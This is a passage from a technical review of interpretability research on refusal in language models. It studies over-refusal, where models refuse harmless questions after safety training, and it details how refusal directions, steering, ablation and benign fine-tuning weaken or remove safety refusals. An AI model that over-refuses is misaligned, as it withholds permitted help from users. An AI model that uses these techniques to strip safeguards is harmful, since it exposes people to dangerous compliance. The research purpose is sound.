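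A value near 1 means the feature is specific to the base model, a value of 0.5 means both models share it, and a value near 0 means it is specific to the fine-tuned model. For example, if the length is 0.2 for the base model and 0.8 for the fine-tuned model, $R_i$ is 0.2, and the feature belongs mostly to the fine-tuned model.

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, turned this into a way to search for side effects without access to the fine-tuning data. They trained crosscoders on layer 14 states from about 200 million tokens of general text and obtained roughly 100,000 features. For each feature, they removed its contribution from the reconstruction and calculated, separately for each model, the multiple of its vector that would best fill the gap. A larger multiple in the fine-tuned model means that fine-tuning amplified the feature, and a smaller one means that it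 weakened the feature. They then used another language model to write a short description of each feature, such as "terms related to chemistry", from the texts that activated it most strongly.

These descriptions are hypotheses about what the features do. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tests the interesting ones by steering with the feature's vector and checking whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts. It also uses a variant that reserves some features for one model from the start. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a model with its fine-tuned version more directly, by learning sparse features of the difference between their MLP computations, so every feature describes something that fine-tuning changed. Crosscoders are more general and can compare models with different architectures, but most of their features describe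 what the models share.

The table sorts the methods by whether the researcher changes anything inside the model.

| Method | What comes out | Observes or intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | How well the old readout still separates two classes | Observes |
| Refitted probe | How well a new linear readout separates them | Observes |
| Difference in means | A direction, to compare between models | Observes |
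| Logit lens | The tokens each layer's state favours | Observes |
| SAE or crosscoder | Features that are stronger, weaker or new | Observes, until someone steers with a feature |
| EAP | An estimated patching effect for each connection | Estimates an intervention without making it |
| Steering | Change in output when a direction is stronger | Intervenes on states |
| Ablation | Change in output when a direction or component is missing | Intervenes on states |
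| Patching within one model | Share of the gap between two prompts that a state restores | Intervenes on states |
| Patching between models | Share of the gap between two models that a state carries over | Intervenes on states |
| Weight patching | Share of that gap that a component's own weights carry over | Intervenes on weights |
| Circuit test | Share of performance that the chosen components keep | Intervenes on states |

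## How does refusal training come to block harmless questions?

Base models rarely refuse anything, so developers train them to. In the simplest version, they pair harmful requests with refusals, mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, and run SFT on the whole set. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* with 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset and 16,000 ordinary instructions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 6% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest before training and 60% afterwards. On a separate set of 420 harmful prompts, most written to get past a model's defences, harmful compliance fell from 66% to 34%.

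To explain the jump in over-refusal, researchers have to identify the mechanism that refusal training creates in the model and which features of a harmless question activate it.

### The refusal direction

In the best-known finding, from 2024, Arditi and colleagues subtracted a chat model's average internal state on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from the model's states suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. When Maskey, Dras and Naseem repeated the removal on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%.

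These interventions are good evidence that the direction drives refusal in the trained model. They don't establish what the direction represents, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than whether the model refuses them. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it, and intervening on the two had different effects. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. The model could therefore refuse a harmless question because it represents the question as harmful, or refuse it without much of a harm signal.

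### How many directions does refusal take?

Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety. A question may be incomplete or assume that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including over-refusal. In the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

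Yet steering with any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The researchers tested the model on 100 prompts it should refuse and 100 it should answer. As they steered harder, the model refused more of both, so no direction increased correct refusals without also increasing mistaken ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

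Removing the safety direction eliminated over-refusals and most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together suppressed refusals much more broadly. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features active in many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to a few.

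Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control a behaviour. They call a behaviour *t*-dimensionally steerable if adding directions improves control until there are *t* of them, and makes little difference after that. For safety refusals in two small chat models, *t* was 1. But in Qwen2.5-3B, three extraction methods gave different directions that all worked. This agrees with Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who, according to *Minionese*, found cones of directions that control refusal. A single direction can be enough to control the behaviour even if the model's representation of it is richer.

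Removing even five directions was not enough to stop refusals that came from an instruction to refuse every request. It barely affected Llama-3.1-8B and made Qwen's answers incoherent. This failure may come partly from how the directions were extracted. Wang and colleagues took the safety directions from states at the end of a prompt, but took the directions for these general refusals from states at the end of a response, when the model had already refused.

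### Did the direction exist before training?

Du and colleagues compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model, a version of it trained further with only SFT, and Meta's fully trained Instruct model. The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the other two. To test whether it still affected refusal in those models, they removed it while the models processed 100 harmful prompts and added it for 100 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

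| Direction used | SFT model, harmful (removed) | SFT model, harmless (added) | Instruct model, harmful (removed) | Instruct model, harmless (added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 98% | 0% |
| From the base model | 99% | 85% | 95% | 8% |
| From the SFT model | 79% | 100% | 36% | 98% |
| From the Instruct model | not tested | not tested | 1% | 100% |

The base model's direction transfers poorly, with one exception. Adding it to the SFT model caused the model to refuse 85% of harmless prompts, so the SFT model's later layers can still respond to it. Removing it made no difference, and the SFT model still refused 79% of harmful prompts after its own direction was removed. In the SFT model, then, the direction can cause refusal but is mostly not needed for it, which suggests that other mechanisms also produce refusals.

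Training clearly changed the direction, and the new direction drives refusals in the Instruct model. It's less clear what the old direction represented. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, so the average difference between its states on harmful and harmless prompts may have reflected harm more than refusal. If so, poor transfer doesn't show that training changed how the model detects harm.

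### From detecting harm to writing a refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured harm detection and refusal separately in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For detection, they fitted linear probes to the vectors that the attention heads and the MLP in each layer add to the residual stream. For refusal, they used a version of the logit lens. Let $R$ be a set of tokens associated with refusing, $C$ a set associated with complying, and $z_i(h)$ the logit that the lens assigns to token $i$ in state $h$. The evidence for refusal in that state is

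$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{i \in R} e^{z_i(h)} - \log\sum_{i \in C} e^{z_i(h)}.$$

The refusal writing of an MLP is how much this evidence rises when the MLP adds its output. For example, if each set holds one token, an MLP's output might raise the logit for "Sorry" from 1 to 3 and lower the logit for "Sure" from 2 to 1. The evidence then rises from −1 to 2, so the MLP's refusal writing is 3. If its refusal writing averages 3 for harmful prompts and 0.5 for harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is 2.5.

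The probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, most easily from early-layer attention outputs, and chat training did not systematically improve this. Harm-selective writing by the MLPs increased in all 18 pairs of base and chat models, while such writing by attention increased in only 12. The MLPs' writing also shifted towards the output. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23% of the positive writing in base models, about what an even spread would give, and 64% in chat models. Chat training thus seems to have linked refusal to a harm signal that the models had already learned in pretraining.

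These figures call for caution for two reasons. The logit lens is more reliable in late layers than in early ones, which could exaggerate the writing near the output, though the same bias affects the base models and so doesn't easily explain a change between base and chat models. The researchers also took readings at the end of a chat template for the chat models but at the end of the plain input for the base models. When they used identical inputs and positions in six of the pairs, MLP writing still increased, but its distribution across layers varied by model.

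To test whether the two stages are connected, the researchers paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones. They copied attention outputs from each harmful prompt into the run on its harmless partner, then repeated this while resetting some later MLP outputs to their original values. Gemma4-12B refused 14 of 100 harmless prompts normally, 58 with the copied attention outputs, and 16 when the later MLP outputs were also reset. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 11, 39 and 14. In these two models, attention outputs from a harmful prompt can therefore make the model refuse a harmless one, mostly through their effect on later MLPs. In three models tested on separate prompts, resetting MLP outputs blocked 27–83% of the shift in refusal evidence, while resetting attention outputs at the same depths blocked at most 19%.

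The account doesn't fit every model. In Qwen3.5-9B, copying the attention outputs left the number of refusals unchanged at 29. It also doesn't identify particular layers. In Gemma4-12B, the MLPs that the researchers selected blocked 82% of the shift towards refusal, but an equal number of MLPs chosen at random from the later layers blocked 74%.

Natural over-refusals look like a weaker version of the response to harmful requests. The XSTest questions that models refused had a stronger harm signal in attention, and more refusal writing by the MLPs, than the ones they answered, but the harm signal was still weaker than for harmful requests. This suggests that the mistake often begins with harm detection, before the MLPs write the refusal. However, the evidence consists of averages over groups of prompts, and Weng and colleagues did not intervene on these questions.

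### Do different kinds of refusal training leave different mechanisms?

Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models in three ways: plain SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and ORPO, a kind of preference training. Each cell in the table gives over-refusal on XSTest, followed by harmful compliance on the 420 harmful prompts.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
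|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6% / 66% | 0% / 72% | 17% / 33% |
| Plain SFT | 60% / 34% | 36% / 31% | 62% / 7% |
| SFT with reasoning | 43% / 7% | 1% / 8% | 24% / 4% |
| ORPO | 34% / 1% | 32% / 0% | 32% / 4% |

Plain SFT produced the most over-refusal in every model. After training with reasoning, Gemma refused only 1% of the harmless questions and still answered just 8% of the harmful ones, so a model can refuse most harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. Some of the gap between plain SFT and training with reasoning could come from phrasing, since the researchers counted over-refusals by searching for set phrases, and this would miss refusals that a model worded differently after reasoning.

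The training methods also produced different refusal mechanisms. In all three models, the refusal directions after plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. In Llama, patching had the largest effect at a single late attention head after plain SFT, and that head worked against refusal. The largest effect was in a late MLP after training with reasoning, and was spread over several MLPs after ORPO. In Gemma, the components tested after plain SFT and ORPO all promoted refusal to a similar degree, and Nguyen and colleagues link this uniformity to the model's over-refusal. Their Llama results are evidence against this as a general explanation, because after plain SFT Llama refused many more harmless questions than Gemma did, even though its mechanism was much less uniform.

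They conclude that the training method shapes refusal, and not just the data. But the two SFT versions use the same method and train on different answers, so comparing them tests the effect of data. ORPO differed in data as well as method, because it used a different collection of 11,179 prompts. The experiment does show that models can start from the same weights, learn to refuse from closely related data, and end up with different internal mechanisms.

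### Wording shared with harmful examples

A request such as "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" combines a harmful intention with a polite opening and the harmless activity of making a video. When the training answer is a refusal, SFT makes that refusal more likely given the entire prompt, and the loss doesn't restrict the association to the word "fake".

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, use the term "refusal triggers" for harmless cues that come to elicit refusal. To test for them, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open one and retrieve documents legally and securely. They then produced three levels of rewording, each less similar to the original than the last. At the third level, the request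 no longer mentioned the filing cabinet and was only about obtaining documents safely from an office.

They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 without the usual refusals, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x, \text{answer}),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the refusals. With $\alpha = 1$, the harmless examples don't count, so a model can minimise the loss by refusing everything. It refused 100% of the rewritten requests, which says little about triggers. The results with $\alpha = 0.2$ are more informative:

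| Prompt | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with the harm removed | 4% | 71% |
| Reworded, level 1 | 3% | 71% |
| Reworded, level 2 | 3% | 64% |
| Reworded, level 3 | 2% | 45% |

The model refused less often as the wording moved further from the training requests. The prompts at level 3 are also shorter and vaguer, so similarity may not be the only reason for the decline. Refusal was also linked to similarity in the hidden states of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. The ordinary questions it refused had states closer to those of the triggers than the ones it answered did.

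Specific triggers can't fully explain why models refuse harmless questions, though. In another experiment, Xue and colleagues used ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, and the fine-tuned Llama 3 model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, up from none. These problems have very little in common with harmful requests, so the model seems to have acquired a general habit of refusing in addition to any specific triggers. When the researchers replaced the ordinary instructions with harmless prompts based on the triggers, refusals of maths problems fell to 1%, which shows that the choice of harmless training examples affects how far refusal spreads.

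### The task matters as well as the words

Whether a model refuses a prompt containing sensitive text depends partly on the task. Maskey and colleagues put such text into 12 kinds of task and gave the prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It wrongly refused 37% of the translation prompts, 28% of those asking whether a text was positive or negative, and 24% of those asking for keywords, but fewer than 2% of those asking it to label parts of speech or shuffle the words.

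In the middle layers, the model's internal states cluster by task. A harmless prompt that the model refuses lies in the cluster for its task, close to the prompts the model answers, rather than with the refused harmful requests. For each task, the researchers computed an over-refusal direction by subtracting the average state of answered harmless prompts from that of refused ones. The best single direction captured 47% of this set of directions, compared with 80% of the corresponding set for harmful requests.

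That large gap occurred only in Llama. The figures were 75% and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% and 74% for Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma, the directions for over-refusal and harmful refusal were also nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. The clustering by task appeared in all three models, but the claim that over-refusal needs many directions is well supported only for Llama.

In Llama, removing the general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmless requests from 55% to 25% and refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. Correct refusals fell more than mistaken ones, as one would expect if the two kinds of refusal overlap only partly.

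The findings on wording and on tasks are compatible, because a task instruction such as "Translate the following sentence" is also part of the prompt's wording, and the model may learn to associate it with refusing. To test this, researchers could add harmless translation requests with sensitive content to the training data, retrain, and check whether over-refusal falls only on translation requests.

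### Is over-refusal located in particular components?

Maskey and colleagues also looked for attention heads responsible for Llama's over-refusals. For each pair of prompts, one refused and one answered, they copied a single head's output at the last token from the answered prompt into the refused one. The strongest heads, all in late layers, each turned only 3 of 49 refusals into answers. Steering the residual stream at one late layer worked far better, cutting over-refusal from 55% to about 18%.

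Steering the residual stream at one layer can stop a refusal even if that layer contributed nothing to it, so the effect doesn't show that over-refusal is located there. The stream at that layer holds the sum of what every earlier component has added, whereas one head's output is a small part of that sum. Suppose that the first token of a refusal leads the first token of an answer by 3 logits, and that six components each contribute 0.5 to the lead. Replacing the output of one component with a neutral value leaves a lead of 2.5, so the model still refuses. Steering the whole stream enough to lower the lead by 4 changes it to −1, so the model answers.

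Patching single heads rarely reversed a refusal, so most over-refusals probably don't depend on any one of the heads tested. This doesn't show that refusal is spread throughout the model, because a handful of heads could compensate for one another, and patching them one at a time would miss that. The experiment also left out the MLPs, which wrote most of the refusal signal in the models that Weng and colleagues studied. Counting only completed flips misses heads that weakened a refusal without reversing it. The sample is also small, and 3 out of 49 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Maskey and colleagues write that they have not identified the responsible circuits.

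### Refusing for safety and refusing for lack of knowledge

Developers also train models to decline questions they can't answer reliably. If these refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals, training one kind could change the other. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts to test for a shared mechanism. One template asks how to find someone's phone number. If the person is fictional, the model should decline because there is no answer, and if the target is real and sensitive, it should decline for safety. Each of these prompts has a slightly different partner that the model should answer normally. The researchers kept only sets on which all six models behaved as intended, so the results describe clear-cut cases.

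For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues averaged the difference between the states for refused prompts and their partners. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. The paper also reports that when each direction is scaled to length 1, its component along the direction halfway between them has length 0.92–0.95. This follows from the cosine similarity, because for any two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$, that component has length $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.92 for $c$ = 0.70. The length would be 0.71 even if the vectors were perpendicular.

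The researchers used probes to test whether one kind of refusal relies more heavily on the shared part, which cosine similarity can't show because it is symmetric. They trained a probe to separate refused safety prompts from their partners and tested it on the knowledge prompts, then did the same in reverse. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Models | Safety probe on knowledge prompts | Knowledge probe on safety prompts |
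|---|---|---|
| Three released chat models | 80–86% | 58–59% |
| The same models after both refusal trainings | 85–86% | 60–63% |

The asymmetry existed before the researchers tuned the models, so their training did not create it. It may still come from the refusal training that the developers did before releasing the models. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on the shared component. Alternatively, the knowledge probe may have picked up an easier cue, such as an unfamiliar name. In that case, it would have learned little about refusal in general, even though it was about 95% accurate on its own kind of prompt.

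The two kinds of refusal separate most clearly in the last layers. Under the logit lens, the common direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the directions runs from words such as "presently" to words such as "illegal" and "privacy". In steering examples, the parts specific to each kind changed the reason the model gave for refusing. Son and colleagues therefore describe refusal as a shared commitment to refuse, with late layers adding the reason.

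The order of training made a large difference. Each cell below gives accuracy on the MMLU exam and the maths benchmark GSM8K, followed by over-refusal on XSTest.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 63% / 66% / 26% | 69% / 63% / 35% | 71% / 48% / 83% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 62% / 67% / 15% | 70% / 70% / 18% | 70% / 52% / 32% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 47% / 35% / 75% | 61% / 60% / 66% | 60% / 45% / 84% |

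Son and colleagues conjecture that when safety training comes first, it suppresses answering in general before knowledge training can make refusals more selective. Some of their figures fit this. Llama declined 82% of the questions in a set of real search queries when safety training came first, compared with 41% when knowledge training came first. Part of the loss in general ability may be unwillingness to answer, since a declined exam question earns no marks, but the exam scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers.

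The single-stage results suggest instead that the last stage matters most. Knowledge training alone raised Llama's over-refusal from 26% to 60%. Safety training alone lowered it to 12%, probably because the safety data were designed to teach the model to answer harmless questions that look harmful. Qwen followed the same pattern, but safety training alone left Gemma's over-refusal at 80%. Llama's MMLU score after safety and then knowledge training was also well below its score after either one alone (57% and 66%), so the last stage can't explain everything either. The probe asymmetry also appeared in the safety-first models, so it doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

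## Why can harmless training data weaken refusal?

Fine-tuning can make a safety-trained model refuse too little, even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. The share of answers to harmful requests that a GPT-4 judge gave its worst harmfulness rating rose from 0.3% to 16% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

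Some harmless datasets weaken refusal more than others. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it answered with a numbered plan, but it still refused when the same amount of training used school maths problems instead.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model forget what it learned about harm. Its internal states may then no longer separate a question about robbing a bank from one about opening an account.

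Another is that the training gradients conflict with safety. Let $g_{\text{task}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the new data and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient of the loss on refusals of harmful requests. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{task}}$, so to first order it changes the loss on refusals by

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{safe}}^\top g_{\text{task}}.$$

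For a model with two weights, if $g_{\text{task}}$ = (3, −1), $g_{\text{safe}}$ = (−1, 1) and $\eta$ = 0.01, the inner product is −4 and a gradient step on the task raises the loss on refusals by 0.04. If the inner product were positive, the step would make refusals more likely.

The third explanation is that the model still recognises harmful requests, but this no longer leads it to refuse. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) divides refusal into three stages: recognising a harmful request, beginning to refuse, and completing the refusal. Fine-tuning could disrupt the second stage and leave the first intact.

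Forgetting and a disrupted step are competing explanations of what changed inside the fine-tuned model. Gradient conflict would explain why training caused that change, so it could be true alongside either one. Qi and colleagues mentioned forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as possible causes but tested neither.

### Harmful requests remain distinguishable

Cao and colleagues tested for forgetting in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, which have between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Three of the five harmless training datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, contain varied instructions with helpful answers. The other two are GSM8K, which contains maths word problems, and MedQA, which contains medical exam questions. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset using LoRA and three random seeds, which produced 120 versions. They produced the other 18 by fully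 fine-tuning two of the models on the three instruction datasets.

Cao and colleagues classify 84 of the 138 models as having weakened refusal because their harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal every time, while training on MedQA never did. Training on GSM8K weakened it only in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. The most compliant model was a version of Ministral-8B that answered 92% of harmful requests after training on Code-Alpaca, up from 24% before.

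For each original model, the researchers froze the probes that separate harmful from harmless requests and applied them to its fine-tuned versions. At the request's last token, the probes worked as well as before. The AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, and the separation $d'$ was 0.97 to 1.13 times its original size. How much of this separation a model retained was unrelated to how much its compliance had risen.

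In the models with weakened refusal, fine-tuning moved a request's state at this position by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the average harmful and average harmless states. But the movement did not bring harmful and harmless requests closer together on the probe's scale.

These results are strong evidence against forgetting, at least of the kind a probe can measure, but they don't show that the model kept everything it learned in safety training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports, as Weng and colleagues did, that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts, almost as well as the aligned models trained from them. Fine-tuning could therefore have erased something that safety training added, while the older distinction survived.

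### The change just before the answer

The results differ at the chat template's last token, where the model computes the first token of its answer. There the frozen probes retained a median of 38% of the original separation in models with weakened refusal, and 87% in the others. With the original threshold, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

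Only harmful requests were misclassified. Their scores drifted towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests stayed where they were and none crossed the threshold. The scores still mostly ranked the two kinds of request in the right order, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, so a new threshold would sort most requests correctly.

Two changes reduced the separation. The gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 0.53 of its original size, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30, because some harmful requests drifted much further than others. Since $d'$ is the gap divided by the spread, these figures imply a retention of about

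$$\frac{0.53}{1.30} \approx 0.41.$$

The reported median is 0.38. The two figures can differ because the median of a set of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the medians. Suppose three models have gaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and spreads of 1.5, 1.0 and 1.25. Their retentions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.48, with a median of 0.48, but dividing the median gap by the median spread gives 0.5/1.25 = 0.40.

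Across all 138 models, the more compliance had risen, the less separation remained. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.87, and within single models it ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. But a given level of retention does not correspond to the same rise in compliance in every model. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B retained only 0.42–0.50 of the separation, although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points. Versions of Qwen3-32B whose compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points retained 0.57–0.76.

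The drift also varied with the individual request. Cao and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 was the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 was its average for harmful ones. At the template's last token, harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median score of 0.39, and those it refused had a median of 0.62. At the request's last token, the answered requests still had a median of 0.95. The original model's scores were poor predictors of which requests would be answered after fine-tuning, so most of the answered requests had not been borderline from the start.

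A lower score did not always lead Llama to answer. After Alpaca training, it answered a request for email-scraping tools, whose score had fallen from 0.65 to 0.01. It still declined to explain how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, though the score for that request had fallen from 0.97 to 0.30.

The researchers also examined one seed of each LoRA run at several points during training. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template's last token had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final value of 0.45. Compliance had risen by a median of only 9 points by then, compared with 22 by the end of training. The states would be expected to change earlier than the behaviour if the first change caused the second. The same order would also occur if both changes came from the same weight changes and the behaviour had a threshold,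 because a refusal stays the model's most likely answer until another answer becomes more likely.

### Controls for the probe and the prompts

The contrast between the two positions survived several checks. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained.

| What was measured | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal kept |
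|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harm, refitted probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harm, frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Harm, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Harm, XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Request length, frozen probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Refitting recovered only part of the loss at the template's last token.

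The main sets of harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could partly rely on differences in style. Requests from other sources are a harder test. On these, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, with an AUROC of 0.83–0.96 for separating harmful requests from ordinary ones and only 0.67–0.93 for separating them from harmless requests that looked harmful. Retention at the request's last token also fell to 0.84 in models with weakened refusal. Most of the harm information at the request therefore survived, but the near-perfect figures apply only to the main collections.

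The last row is a control for general disruption. Every fine-tune trains the model on what to write first, so the states at the template's last token can be expected to change for many reasons. The length probe lost separation there in every fine-tuned model, but by similar amounts whether or not refusal had weakened. The harm probe lost far more separation where refusal had weakened. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal retained less harm separation than every version that kept refusing. The length probe split the versions as cleanly in only two models.

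The probe at the template's last token may measure the model's tendency to refuse more than it measures harm. In the original models, it flagged 47–83% of the harmless requests that looked harmful, which aligned models often refuse by mistake. The probe at the request's last token flagged only 1–6% of them. If the template probe partly measures whether the model is about to refuse, its close relation to compliance is less surprising and less informative about what caused the change.

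Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. They did not alter any internal states, so their results cannot show whether the change at the template's last token causes the weaker refusal or only occurs alongside it.

### How sensitive refusal is to small weight changes

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find the weights responsible for weakened refusal. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training until harmful compliance on a set of test requests was 0%, then fine-tuned all their weights on 100 Alpaca examples. Compliance rose to 60–86% in the Llama versions and 68–72% in the Qwen versions.

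To find where refusal was most fragile, they measured Fisher sharpness, which describes how strongly a small change in the weights can change a model's answers. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, let $g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer. This gradient lists how quickly the answer's log-probability changes with each weight. The Fisher matrix is the average of its products with itself:

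$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^\top.$$

If the answers are samples from the model itself, then a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ shifts the distribution of answers by about

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of $F$, which gives the effect of moving in the most sensitive direction.

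For example, take a model with two weights and two prompts whose gradients are (4, 1) and (4, −1). Averaging the products gives

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sharpness is 16. Changing the first weight by 0.1 shifts the answers by ½ × 16 × 0.01 = 0.08, while the same change to the second shifts them by 0.005. The first weight accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the total sensitivity, so nearly all the risk to this model comes from changes to that weight.

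Guo and colleagues computed a separate matrix for each weight matrix in each layer, using harmful prompts paired with refusals and, for comparison, science exam questions paired with correct answers. Before the extra safety training, the most sensitive directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers, so refusal depended on fewer directions. The safety training then reduced the sharpness for refusals by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers.

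Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples partly reversed this, mostly near the output. In the last layer, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in the MLP matrix that writes to the residual stream. In a model trained on science questions and then on the same Alpaca examples, sharpness for science answers rose 1.2-fold in the same matrix. In the middle layers, sharpness for refusals fell further.

Guo and colleagues interpret this as damage to a narrow route from harm recognition to refusal. One difficulty with using sharpness to explain the damage is timing. Sharpness in the fine-tuned model describes how easily further weight changes would alter its refusals, but the damage came from changing the aligned model's weights. The aligned model had low sharpness, which would normally suggest resistance to small changes.

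The other difficulty is that the answers are fixed refusals, but the formula for $F$ assumes samples from the model. If a refusal's first token has probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$. When $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, this derivative grows from 0.01 to 0.1, and its square, which enters the Fisher matrix, grows a hundredfold. Safety training makes refusals likely and benign fine-tuning makes them unlikely, so the measured sharpness would tend to fall and then rise for this reason alone. This effect can't fully explain the rise, because sharpness rose only in the last layers. Still, the loss of refusals may have caused some of the 11.2-fold rise rather than resulted from it.

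The contrast between refusal and general ability is also weaker than the sharpness figures suggest. In the Llama version with the most safety training, MMLU accuracy fell from 63% to 47% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples, though Qwen's scores fell by only 3 to 5 points.

### Do the training gradients have to conflict with safety?

If conflicting gradients were the main cause, training on examples without such conflict should leave refusal intact. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) introduced a way to rank harmless examples by how closely their gradients resemble those of harmful ones. Guo and colleagues used such a ranking to choose the 100 Alpaca examples least similar to harmful data. They also chose the 100 lowest-ranked examples using a ranking from *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues,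 2025). The table shows harmful compliance after fine-tuning.

| Starting model | 100 random examples | Least similar to harmful data | Bottom of the second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76% | 53% | 67% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83% | 54% | 62% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63% | 55% | 71% |

The examples least similar to harmful data weakened refusal less than random examples did, but they still raised compliance with harmful requests above 50%. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how much refusal weakens but isn't needed to weaken it.

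The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The second ranking depends mainly on the size of each example's gradient, not on whether the gradient conflicts with safety, so the last column doesn't test the explanation. The first ranking compares examples only with harmful data, a method He and colleagues had already found unreliable. When they ranked Alpaca examples this way and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100, the model gave harmful answers to 47% of test requests, compared with 53% after fine-tuning on the bottom 100.

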